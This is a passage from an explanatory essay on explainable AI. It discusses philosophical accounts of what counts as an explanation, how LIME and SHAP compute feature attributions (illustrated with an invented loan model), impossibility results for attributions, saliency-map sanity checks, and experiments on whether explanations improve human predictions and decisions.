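In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez argues that a simplified account need not be strictly true, and that researchers should worry less about what counts as an explanation and more about whether people come to understand the model. He compares such an account to a subway map, which alters the distances between stations and the routes of the tunnels to make the network easier to follow. The map still has to show the right lines, stations and intersections. Páez calls it "true enough", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. Whether a map is true enough depends on its use, since one that serves passengers well would be dangerous for someone planning a new tunnel.

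Páez, following the philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, judges whether a person has understood something by whether that person can answer what-if questions correctly and knows how to bring about a desired change. On this view, understanding is an ability that other people can test.

Combining this standard with a rejection of truth is a little odd, because a correct answer to a what-if question is a true one. Páez replies that many claims about what would have happened cannot be verified, so they need only fit a good theory and the evidence. That is plausible for the climate or for history, but anyone who can run a trained model can change the input and check the result. A weaker truth requirement therefore still applies to explanations of models. They may be false in many respects, but the answers people draw from them must be true.

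Páez says a simplified model must match the opaque model well enough, come with clear information about its limits, and be comprehensible to its intended users. He prefers simplified copies of the whole model, such as small decision trees, to explanations of single decisions. A user can follow a different branch of a tree to see what would have happened to a different applicant. He argues that people who only change one input and watch the output learn that it changed but not why, and that their generalisations rest on very little evidence.

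This contrast seems overstated. A tree that imitates an opaque model also comes from the model's inputs and outputs, so it rests on the same kind of evidence, even if there is more of it. The tree's advantage is that it covers more cases, but its user can still be wrong about why the opaque model behaves as it does.

### The reasons that officials give

Zerilli argues in *Explaining machine learning decisions* that if reasons in everyday terms are enough to judge whether an official's decision was justified, they should normally be enough for the machine that replaces the official. When a council bans tall buildings, for example, residents want to hear the two or three considerations that swayed the majority, such as a wish to protect nearby parks. They don't ask for scans of the councillors' brains, even though a brain is as impossible to follow step by step as a neural network.

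Zerilli relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people can often predict a complicated system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A chess player who can't follow a computer's calculations can assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and so narrow its next move to perhaps four good ones. Zerilli doesn't claim that networks literally believe anything, but he thinks the generalisations they learn can play the role of beliefs when people interpret them. In a well-known case, researchers used LIME to discover that a network was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. In everyday terms, its reason for answering "wolf" was that there was snow, which is enough to show that the classification was unjustified.

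On this view, an explanation needs to be brief and to let people predict the model's outputs significantly better than chance, including on inputs new to the model. It should do at least as well as the reasons human officials give for their decisions. Zerilli admits that it may be impossible to measure how faithfully human reasons reflect human motives. This weakens the standard considerably, since no one could show that an explanation had fallen below it. The human standard may also be low, given Lipton's point that the reasons people offer for hiring and admissions decisions often disguise discrimination.

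One of Zerilli's examples shows why successful prediction isn't enough. A model that predicts reoffending uses age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data, but has no access to race itself. An explanation that cites race might predict the scores quite accurately. Zerilli calls it misleading to some extent but still valuable, because it draws attention to the correlation. However, it falsely implies that a defendant of another race with the same age and record would have received a different score. Fleisher is stricter. He holds that if a bank justifies a refusal by the applicant's low income, the low income must have caused the decision.

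Zerilli agrees with Fleisher that an explanation is not misleading just because it lacks perfect fidelity. But he defends only explanations that help people judge whether a decision was justified, and he gives several limits.

- Everyday reasons are not enough if they don't support reliable predictions. This can happen when many features contribute about equally, because a list long enough to predict from would no longer be brief.
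- Very simple systems barely make decisions at all, so people should expect a full account of how they work.
- Developers who need to repair a malfunction or improve a system have to know more about its internal workings.
- Sometimes the reason is clear but nobody can tell whether it is a good one, because the model has found a correlation that existing knowledge can't explain.

### Understanding the model and understanding the world

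A reviewer faced with an unexplained correlation may understand the model perfectly well but not why the correlation exists in the world. The invented loan model is an extreme case, since any reader can follow it but learns nothing from it about why people fail to repay loans.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that weak evidence for the link between a model and a phenomenon, not the model's opacity, limits how well people can understand the phenomenon through the model. She calls this weakness link uncertainty. If she is right, scientists could learn about a disease from a network whose workings they can't follow, provided they had good independent evidence that it was tracking something about the disease. They would learn much less from a fully transparent model without such evidence.

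The pneumonia model supports her view, because inspecting it could not have revealed that asthma patients had a low death rate because they were treated aggressively. Zerilli points out that in other cases nobody knows of any such third factor. Even a rich explanation of the model then leaves a reviewer unable to judge its recommendation, but Zerilli thinks it would be rash to dismiss the correlation for that reason alone.

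Opacity still matters, because people had to see how the model used asthma before they knew there was anything to investigate. Fleisher treats link uncertainty as one kind of opacity, and adds that removing that uncertainty would not solve the whole problem, because the features of the world that a network tracks may be too complicated for a person to understand even once someone has identified them.

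A scientist who uses a credit model to study default needs evidence that its patterns hold among real borrowers, but an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused them needs an accurate explanation of the model, even if the model is wrong about borrowers.

### Which what-if questions an explanation must answer

These arguments suggest that an explanation gives its reader understanding of a decision if it leads them to correct answers to the what-if questions they want to use it for, even if it is false in other respects. The table applies this test to the straight-line formula for the applicant with an income of 30, savings of 25 and one missed payment.

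| What if... | Straight-line formula | Loan model |
|---|---|---|
| there were no missed payment? | 5.5, approved | 5.5, approved |
| income were 45? | 5.0, approved | 5.0, approved |
| savings were 20? | 4.0, refused | 4.0, refused |
| savings were 10? | 5.0, approved | 2.5, refused |

The formula gives the right answers to the first three questions, which are probably the ones that matter most to this applicant. Its answer to the last is badly wrong, and someone who trusted it might spend 15,000 of their savings to get the loan. A note that the formula holds only for savings between 20 and 40 would fix this. The applicant would then get no answer about savings of 10, which is better than a wrong one.

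Almost any test of a simplified explanation should check that changing only the feature the explanation cites changes the output in the way it implies. It should also check that changing a feature the explanation treats as irrelevant makes no important difference within the range the explanation covers. The test should include inputs that weren't used to produce the explanation.

The answers to the remaining questions depend on the reader, so the same explanation can be adequate for one person and inadequate for another. The explanation that cited race might be enough for someone who only wanted to predict the scores of the next hundred defendants, but it would mislead a regulator who wanted to know whether changing only a defendant's race would have changed the score.

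## What feature attributions allow one to infer about a model

An applicant who sees a bar of +1.5 beside "savings" will probably conclude that their savings helped, and perhaps that saving more would help further. The first conclusion can be right even if the second is wrong. What one can infer from the number depends on how it was calculated, and the two best-known attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, calculate it differently.

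### How LIME fits a simple model around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to explain any model you can run, whatever its internal workings. LIME first splits the input into recognisable parts, such as the words of an email or patches of similar pixels in a photo. It then makes altered copies of the input by removing random parts, runs the model on them, and fits a weighted sum to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The sum uses only a few of the parts, and its coefficients are the explanation.

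In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model

$$\xi(x) = \underset{h \in G}{\arg\min}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - h(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(h), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

Here $x$ is the input, $f$ is the model, and $h$ is a candidate explanation from a family $G$ of simple models. The explanation chosen, $\xi(x)$, is the candidate that makes the total smallest, which is what "arg min" means. Each $z$ is an altered copy of $x$, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts the copy keeps. $D(x,z)$ is the copy's distance from the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks with distance. $\Omega(h)$ penalises complicated explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any sum with more than a chosen number of parts, which rules such sums out.

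For a table of numbers, such as a loan application, the copies can have altered values instead of missing parts. The choice of $\sigma$ can then determine the answer. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that all copies within some range of savings count equally and copies outside it are ignored. The applicant in the invented loan model has savings of 25. A line fitted to the range from 20 to 30 slopes downwards by 0.1 points per thousand, which is right. A line fitted to the range from 10 to 40 slopes downwards by only about 0.035. Over the range from 0 to 40, as before, the line slopes upwards. Each line is the best fit to its range, and LIME's formula does not determine which range the applicant should care about.

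Ribeiro and colleagues knew that a weighted sum might fit badly where a model is highly non-linear, and suggested estimating the quality of the fit and showing it to the user. They called LIME fairly robust to noise from the random choice of copies because the copies are weighted. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty that LIME users should not overlook.

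Statisticians normally report a slope with a margin of error, but the usual output of LIME and SHAP doesn't include one. Users don't learn how often the method would credit a feature the model ignores or miss one it uses. They could estimate the uncertainty by repeating the whole procedure many times, but they would lose much of the speed that makes these methods attractive.

### How Shapley values divide up an output

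*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on Lloyd Shapley's 1953 solution to the game theory problem of fairly dividing what several players earn together. In Shapley's solution, each player receives the amount they add to the total when they join, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join one at a time.

In SHAP the features are the players and the model's output is what they divide. Before any feature arrives, the best guess at the output is its average over some population. When a feature arrives, the method fixes it at the applicant's value and lets the remaining features keep varying as they do in the population. The attribution of feature $j$ is

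$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr], \qquad v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{F \setminus S})\bigr].$$

$F$ is the set of all features and $|F|$ is its size. $S$ is a set of features that have arrived before $j$, and the sum covers every such set, including the empty one. $x_S$ are the applicant's values for the features in $S$, and $X_{F \setminus S}$ are values for all the other features, drawn at random from the population. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those draws, so $v(S)$ is the average output once the features in $S$ have arrived. The term in square brackets is the marginal contribution of $j$, the amount by which its arrival changes that average. The fraction is the share of arrival orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$, where $n!$ means $1 \times 2 \times \dots \times n$. With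 three features, this share is 1/3 when $S$ is empty, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair.

The order in which features are added matters when they interact. A bank might add 2 points to an applicant's score only if the applicant has both a guarantor and a permanent job. When an applicant with both is compared with someone who has neither, the feature added first contributes nothing and the other contributes 2 points. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature an attribution of 1, even though removing either one would lower the score by 2.

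Lundberg and Lee recommend Shapley values because of a uniqueness theorem. Among methods that explain an output as a sum of one number per feature, only Shapley values meet three requirements at once.

- The numbers, added to the starting average, must equal the model's output.
- A feature that is absent from the input must get zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes as much as before or more, whatever the other features are, its attribution must not fall.

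LIME's usual weights break the first requirement or the third. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's fit would produce Shapley values if the weights were chosen in a particular way, based on the number of parts a copy keeps. But these values are uniquely correct only for a given $v$, and treating the absent features differently changes $v$ and therefore the values.

Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly. Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, so software usually relies on samples or on shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

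### The loan applicant's attributions

The loan model is small enough to calculate exactly. Suppose that across the bank's applicants the income term averages 4, $g$(savings) averages 1 and the missed-payments term averages −1, so the average score is 4. This applicant's terms are 3, 2.5 and −2, which add up to a score of 3.5.

If we account for income first, the average score falls from 4 to 3, so income contributes −1. Accounting for savings next raises the average to 4.5, a contribution of +1.5, and the missed payment then lowers it to 3.5, a contribution of −1. Any other order gives the same figures because the model adds its three terms without letting them interact. The attributions must sum to the difference between the applicant's score and the average, which here is −0.5.

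Savings therefore have the only positive attribution, +1.5. But if the applicant saved 5 more, $g$ would fall from 2.5 to 2, lowering their score by 0.5. The attribution compares this applicant's savings term with the average one, which is low because many applicants have savings that earn few points. How the score would respond to a change in savings depends on the slope of $g$ at 25, which the calculation does not use.

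The other two attributions are equal, but changing the features behind them would have different results. With no missed payment, the applicant would score 5.5 and get the loan, while with an average income of 40 they would score 4.5 and still be refused. An attribution of zero can also mislead. Someone with savings of 40 has a $g$ of 1, the average, so their savings get no bar, although they would score 2 points more with savings of 20.

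The attributions depend as much on the comparison group as on the applicant. The average score of 4 falls below the approval threshold, so the attributions explain why this applicant scored slightly lower than a typical refused applicant. An applicant who wants to know why they missed the threshold might prefer a comparison with someone who just reached it, such as a person with an income of 40, savings of 20 and one missed payment.

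| Compared with | Income | Savings | Missed payments | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the average applicant (score 4) | −1 | +1.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| the applicant who just qualifies (score 5) | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

The model and the applicant are the same in both rows, but the attribution for savings changes sign and the one for the missed payment disappears. Neither row is a mistake, but readers can't tell what the bars mean if a chart leaves out the comparison.

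### Attributions to the model and to the world

Another choice arises when features are correlated. Suppose a simpler model scores applicants on income/10 alone. It also receives their postcode but ignores it, and everyone in a given postcode has the same income. For an applicant whose income term is 1 below the average, the formula above assigns −1 to income and 0 to postcode.

Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP differently, so that adding a feature updates the expected values of the features still absent. Learning the postcode then reveals the income, so whichever of the two is added first gets the full −1, and on average each gets −0.5, even though the postcode did not affect the score. In practice, Lundberg and Lee simplified the calculation by treating features as independent, which leads back to the first version, and most software does the same. *Statistical and Structural Approaches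 to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the first version interventional and the second observational, and notes that only the interventional version guarantees a score of zero for a feature the model ignores.

The interventional and observational versions answer different questions, though researchers have argued over which is right. An auditor who suspects that a model uses race needs the interventional version, because the question is about the model itself. A doctor who trusts a model and hopes to learn from it about a disease would be better served by the observational version, which takes account of how symptoms occur together. Most people agree that an explanation should be faithful, but they don't always specify whether it should be faithful to the model or to the part of the world the model describes.

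The interventional version has its own drawback. It mixes one person's values with other people's, so it may run a medical model on pregnant men. The training data contained no such cases, so the model's outputs for them may be erratic, but those outputs still enter the average. A dishonest developer can also disguise how a model treats real cases by making its outputs innocuous on inputs that never occur in practice.

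### A theorem about what attributions cannot settle

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that the trouble with the applicant's savings extends well beyond one odd model. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties.

- **Completeness.** The attributions sum to the difference between the output and the average output: $\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$.
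- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

The interventional version of SHAP has both properties. Integrated Gradients also has them under mild conditions. It is a method for neural networks that adds up the model's slope along a straight path from a reference input to the actual one.

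The theorem also assumes that the comparison population includes some values of the feature outside the neighbourhood of the input, and that the model class is rich enough to contain models that behave in any specified way inside that neighbourhood and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

Now suppose someone wants to use an attribution to decide between two hypotheses, for example that the score rises with savings near the applicant's value, or that it falls. Call the test's sensitivity the probability that it reports "falls" when the score does fall, and its specificity the probability that it doesn't report "falls" when the score rises, each taken for the worst model in the class. Then, for any test that uses only the attribution,

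$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin achieves a total of exactly 1, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than a guess.

In the loan model, the savings attribution is $g(25)$ minus the average of $g$. If we keep $g$ as it is between 20 and 30 and redraw it everywhere else, the attribution is +1.5 when the new curve averages 1, 0 when it averages 2.5, and −1.5 when it averages 4. In all three cases, the applicant's score responds to small changes in savings in the same way. A curve that rises through 2.5 at savings of 25 and averages 1 also gives +1.5, so someone who sees +1.5 can't tell the rising curve from the falling one. If they answer "falls" with probability $q$, they are right with probability $q$ about the falling curve and $1-q$ about the rising one, and these add up to 1.

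Whatever difference in behaviour a person wants to detect near the input, some models differ in exactly that respect and still share an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that this is a stronger result than the fact that some pair of models will always share an attribution, which is true because any summary leaves something out.

A better reply is that the theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions may be more reliable for trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested a very simple family of models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a bell curve, and showed that for a range of comparison populations the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also ran experiments on five standard tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks, took 20 examples, moved one feature at a time up and down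 by as much as a tenth of its range, and recorded how the output changed. They then checked whether the attributions could have predicted those changes.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, such as LIME and the plain gradient (the slope of the output at the input), sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on the images.

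The image results seem the least telling, because Bilodeau and colleagues treated each pixel as a feature, while people reading a heat map usually care about whole regions. The results on tables are harder to dismiss, since they include credit data and address the kind of question an applicant would ask. SHAP's formula comes with no guarantee that it predicts the effect of changes, but people use it for that. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study in *Nature* in which Liu and others took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria for cancer trials had no effect on survival results. The theorem shows that the values alone could not support this conclusion, though it doesn't show that the conclusion was false.

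### What remains possible

The theorem does not apply to linear models, which most attribution methods describe correctly. It also does not rule out using the plain gradient, which reliably shows how the output responds to a sufficiently small change, or the most straightforward method, which is to change the input and run the model again. Raising savings from 20 to 30 in the loan model lowers the score from 4.0 to 3.0, which one could not have inferred from the attribution of +1.5.

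Bilodeau and colleagues worked out how many runs such a test needs. Suppose the output can never change more than $L$ times as fast as the feature, and someone wants to know whether the feature can move the output by at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. If they try $n$ random values, they never raise a false alarm, and they detect a real effect with probability at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

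With $L = 1$, a distance of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, five runs give a probability of about 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially when several features may have to change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a probability above 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs. A developer can do that many, but an applicant usually can't run the bank's model even once.

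In *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, Oh (2024) agrees with Fleisher that approximate explanations can be useful within known limits, and adds that scientists must test what the explanations suggest. Oh takes Bilodeau and colleagues' results as a reason to design methods for particular tasks. This seems right, but he also assumes from the outset that the methods he defends do better than random attribution. For SHAP this is disputed, and a scientist would have to establish it for each model and each question. The attribution only suggests a hypothesis, and any support for it comes from the scientist's test.

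### Heat maps from untrained networks

An explanation of a model should at least depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this for methods that explain image classifiers with heat maps. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

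The plain gradient and GradCAM passed the test, producing clearly different maps once the network's parameters were randomised. Guided Backpropagation, which modifies the gradient to give cleaner pictures, hardly changed. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using a trained model. With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the values bore no relation to the original ones almost as soon as randomisation began, but the bird in the photo remained visible after several stages, so somebody judging by eye might have accepted the map of a largely random network as an explanation.

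Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images may have produced these failures. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A trained network's map should highlight it, and an untrained network's map may too, so the two can match even if the method works.

They therefore designed tasks in which the right map would look different. In one, the network had to decide whether a digit's bottom half had been erased. In another, each picture paired an object that determined the label, such as an espresso, with an irrelevant one, such as a baboon. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation's maps differed between trained and untrained networks, and in the trained network they highlighted the espresso.

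This undermines the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model. But we still learn almost nothing about the trained network from the maps that Adebayo and colleagues examined, because an untrained network would have produced nearly the same ones. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method which ignores the model is useless for explaining it. They conclude that the test is too weak to choose between methods, since both methods they tried now pass. Passing does prove little, because a method that turned the network's parameters into random noise would also pass.

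### When methods disagree

A developer who is unsure of one method might try several. Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% said they had come across conflicting explanations in their daily work. This is the share of interviewees who had met the problem, not how often any two methods conflict.

Methods can also disagree without any of them being wrong. For the applicant's savings, the gradient is −0.1 per thousand, SHAP gives +1.5 and LIME gives a slope that depends on its range. Each number correctly measures something different. The disagreement does harm when people take all three as answers to a single question, such as whether savings helped. Krishna and colleagues call for evaluation measures that would help people pick out the reliable explanation, but such measures could work only once somebody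 had decided what the explanation was for.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that attribution methods agree about them, and lets developers adjust how much the methods disagree. If the training works by making the model simpler around each input, the agreement is useful, because the methods have less to disagree about. But agreement between two methods isn't evidence that either supports the inference a person wants to draw. For example, SHAP and Integrated Gradients would agree exactly about the loan applicant if both used the same reference applicant, and both could give savings a positive score.

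### Correlated features and retrained models

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a limit that applies even when people only want to know which features matter most. It concerns features that carry nearly the same information. Suppose that income and savings rise and fall together among a bank's applicants. The bank could train its model twice and get two equally accurate versions, one relying mainly on income and the other mainly on savings. A faithful ranking puts income first for one version and savings first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. A ranking therefore cannot be both faithful and stable if it must also be complete, meaning that it places one of the two features above the other. This is the natural sense of "complete" for a ranking and is unrelated to whether attributions add up.

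The proof takes four lines, and a computer has checked it. The severity of the problem depends on the type of model. For gradient-boosted trees, a common choice for tabular data, the paper derives a ratio of $1/(1-\rho^2)$ between the attributions of two features with correlation $\rho$. At a correlation of 0.9, one feature's attribution would be about five times the other's, although the paper notes that the formula needs a correction to match experiments. For the Lasso, a linear method that may keep one of two similar features and drop the other, the ratio is infinite.

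*The Attribution Impossibility* also proposes a fix that uses an ensemble of models, and proves that no alternative of the same kind does better on one property without doing worse on another. An ensemble seems a good choice for a scientist who wants to know which measurements carry information about a disease. It is less useful to an applicant whom a bank refused using one particular model. The applicant would do better with an explanation that treated income and savings as a single group, or left them tied.

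*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* still lists sensitivity to correlated features and misleading scores among the limitations of Shapley values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, includes a reporting checklist alongside its mathematics. The checklist is sensible because an attribution is nearly uninterpretable unless readers know its comparison group and how it treats absent features.

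### Inferences that an attribution does support

Someone who knows the comparison group can read exact SHAP values as a breakdown of the difference between a score and the group's average. The loan applicant scored 0.5 below the average, and because the model's terms don't interact, their savings term is 1.5 above the average savings term. If the comparison is with a single reference applicant, the savings attribution of −0.5 in the table's second row also means that replacing this applicant's savings with the reference applicant's would raise the score by 0.5. This inference fails in a model with interactions, as the guarantor example showed.

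An attribution can also reveal that a model uses a feature. The interventional version gives zero to any feature the model ignores, so if the value for race is further from zero than approximation error could explain, race affects the output for at least some combinations of inputs. An auditor could act on that finding, but could not take a zero as proof that the model ignores race, because positive and negative effects may have cancelled out.

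LIME's coefficients can be used to predict how small changes to the input will affect the model's output, if the fit is good and the changes stay within the range LIME sampled. A coefficient can also suggest something to investigate, even when the quality of the fit is unknown. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorted messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting". They could check this in the training data, where 99% of the messages containing the word were about atheism.

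Feature attributions allow one to infer the most when one already knows something about the model's form. Suppose the applicant learns that the score changes by a fixed amount for each extra thousand of income, and that the average income is 40. Their own income is 10 below that and has an attribution of −1, so each thousand must be worth 0.1 points. They need another 1.5 points, so they can infer that an income of 45 would be enough, which is correct. The same reasoning fails for savings, because the model isn't linear in savings. If the average savings were 15, the applicant would infer that each extra thousand adds 0.15 points, when for them it subtracts 0.1.

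## Whether people predict and decide better with explanations

The loan applicant who worked out that an income of 45 would be enough drew a correct inference about the model. A loan officer usually wants to know something else, such as whether the applicant would repay. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, distinguish three things that an explanation might help a person to know:

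- the right answer to the task, such as whether the applicant would repay
- the model's answer
- whether the model's answer is wrong.

A review of 32 papers that tested explanations on people found that every quantitative measure of understanding concerned one of a few things a person might want to know. A doctor, for example, mainly wants the right diagnosis, while a developer wants to know where the model errs.

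### What an explanation can add by itself

Chen and colleagues argue that if a person knows nothing about the task, an explanation can improve only their knowledge of the model's answers. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods all compute explanations from the model, without using the right answers.

1. Suppose the person can't see the prediction. $E$ carries information about $g$, so it can help them guess $g(x)$.
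2. Suppose they can see it. They already know $g(x)$, and what they lack is $f(x)$. In a yes-or-no task this is the same as not knowing whether the model is wrong, since either fact settles the other. $E$ contains nothing about $f$ that $g$ doesn't contain, and Chen and colleagues assume that $g(x)$ is already the best answer anyone could get out of $g$. The person can therefore do no better than accept the prediction.

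Their example is an alien who has to sort texts by topic without understanding any human language. An explanation highlights the word "basketball". The alien can learn that the model associates this string of characters with sports, but cannot tell whether the association is correct.

Even a stated confidence of 55% would give the alien reason to doubt a prediction only if the alien knew that the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. Somebody could establish that only by comparing predictions with right answers. Chen and colleagues recommend adding this kind of information to explanations, for instance how often the model is right when it relies on a particular word.

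The alien lacks what they call "intuition", meaning any knowledge or belief about the particular task. Someone may know that a feature is irrelevant, or that it matters in the opposite direction from the one the model assumes. In the invented loan model, an explanation might show that savings above 20 lower the score. A loan officer can infer from this that the model is probably wrong about some of these people, but only if the officer already knows that extra savings don't make people worse borrowers.

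Intuitions can also mislead. Chen and colleagues mention a model that detects fake hotel reviews partly by the word "Chicago". The word was a good clue because the fake reviews in this dataset came from paid writers describing Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay are less likely to mention a particular street or neighbourhood. Most readers would think the word irrelevant and distrust the prediction, and a reader who rejected it for that reason would have done worse.

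Chen and colleagues ran an experiment in which 242 people judged whether someone earned more than $50,000, given the person's age and education, a prediction and a highlighted feature. Some participants saw the features labeled only "A" and "B". They agreed with the prediction 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for participants who saw the features' real names. Half of the predictions contradicted what most people believe about income, so participants who knew the real names had reason to disagree.

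A narrower comparison covered the 70 people who believed that education matters more than age and that both raise income. When the prediction matched their beliefs, they agreed with it 90.71% of the time if the explanation highlighted education and 83.57% if it highlighted age. The explanation changed people's decisions, but the experiment measured agreement, not accuracy, so we don't know whether those decisions improved.

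### Predicting what a model will answer

Forward simulation tests whether people can predict a model's output. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used it in experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Every version gave the same prediction for all but one of the test apartments, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the experimenters presented the model.

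In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions significantly more accurately than the others. Those who saw all eight weights guessed worst, even worse than people who saw no weights. This supports Lipton's view that a linear model is interpretable only if it is small enough.

Being able to predict the model did not lead to better decisions. After guessing the model's prediction, participants saw the actual one and gave their own estimate of the apartment's price. The model was more accurate than participants on ordinary apartments, so following it closely would have improved their estimates. But people who saw the two-feature formula followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box.

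The test ended with two unusual apartments, including an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who could see that weight could have used it to spot the mistake, but they corrected it less than participants who couldn't see it. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

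Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that seeing the weights had overloaded people, so they failed to notice how odd the apartment was. Two further experiments support this. When participants estimated every price before they saw the model, those who could see the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. These results undermine the assumption that showing people a model's workings will protect them from its mistakes. They are not a reason to avoid interpretable models, which a developer or auditor can take time to inspect.

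Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict a neural network's outputs. Their 32 students made 2,166 predictions about models that either classified film reviews as positive or negative, or used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned over $50,000. In earlier tests, people could predict correctly for the wrong reasons, because an explanation can reveal the model's answer and because people can guess the true answer if the model is usually right. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal tested students on inputs other than the explained ones and chose cases so that the model was wrong half the time. They compared the students' accuracy before and after seeing explanations.

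| Explanation | Film reviews (62.67% before) | Personal details (70.74% before) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +0.99 | +11.25 |
| Anchor: a rule that almost guarantees the prediction | +1.71 | +5.01 |
| Prototype: a similar past case | +3.68 | +1.68 |
| Decision boundary: steps to an input with the opposite prediction | −1.93 | +5.27 |
| All four together | +3.80 | +0.33 |

The changes are in percentage points. Only LIME's gain on personal details was statistically significant, with a margin of error of nearly 9 points either way. Hase and Bansal also divided the same data by type of test. In that analysis, prototypes gave a significant gain of 9.53 points when students had to predict how the model would respond to an altered version of an input they could see. Across both analyses, two of twenty comparisons were significant. Chance alone would produce one on average, so both gains need replication.

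In one of their failed cases, the model had rated a film review as positive, and the Anchor explanation consisted of one word, "bittersweet". Students had to predict the model's answer for an altered review that said "teary" instead. The explanation applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it didn't help them.

### Early experiments on joint decisions

When a person makes the final decision, they usually see the model's prediction, and an explanation is meant to help them tell when to overrule it. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) illustrates why this matters in medicine with a study of networks for diagnosing Covid-19 from chest X-rays, many of which relied on features such as text markers and the position of the patient's shoulders. A doctor who doesn't know what a model relies on can't easily tell when to distrust it.

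In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people and a model do better together than either does alone. Earlier studies had found gains from explanations only where the model alone beat both the person and the team, so anything that made people defer to the model more would raise their score. Bansal and colleagues therefore used a model about as accurate as the participants, on tasks that included judging the sentiment of reviews and answering law school admission questions. The teams beat both the person and the model, but explanations didn't increase this advantage. They made people more likely to accept the model's recommendation whether or not it was right.

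Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, kept the predictions fixed and varied the quality of the explanations. They asked 1,058 people to guess ages from photos of faces. People guessing alone were wrong by 10.0 years on average, and people who saw the model's prediction by 8.4. Others also saw a heat map:

- With a map that Integrated Gradients produced from the model itself, the average error was 8.0 years.
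- With a map from another network, which had learned to rely on the background, it was 8.5.
- With a random map that highlighted the edge of the photo, it was 8.7.

The differences between the heat maps were not significant, and the bad maps did not significantly reduce how closely people followed the model. The experiment had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. But people did equally well, with an error of 8.0 years, when they saw no heat map and the experimenters introduced the model as a teammate called Pat.

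In a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked about three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without a model, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A sound model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when heat maps accompanied its predictions. They were also shown deliberately biased models, one of which rated pneumonia likely in patients aged 80 or over. These models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and still lowered it by 9.1 points with them, even though the maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray.

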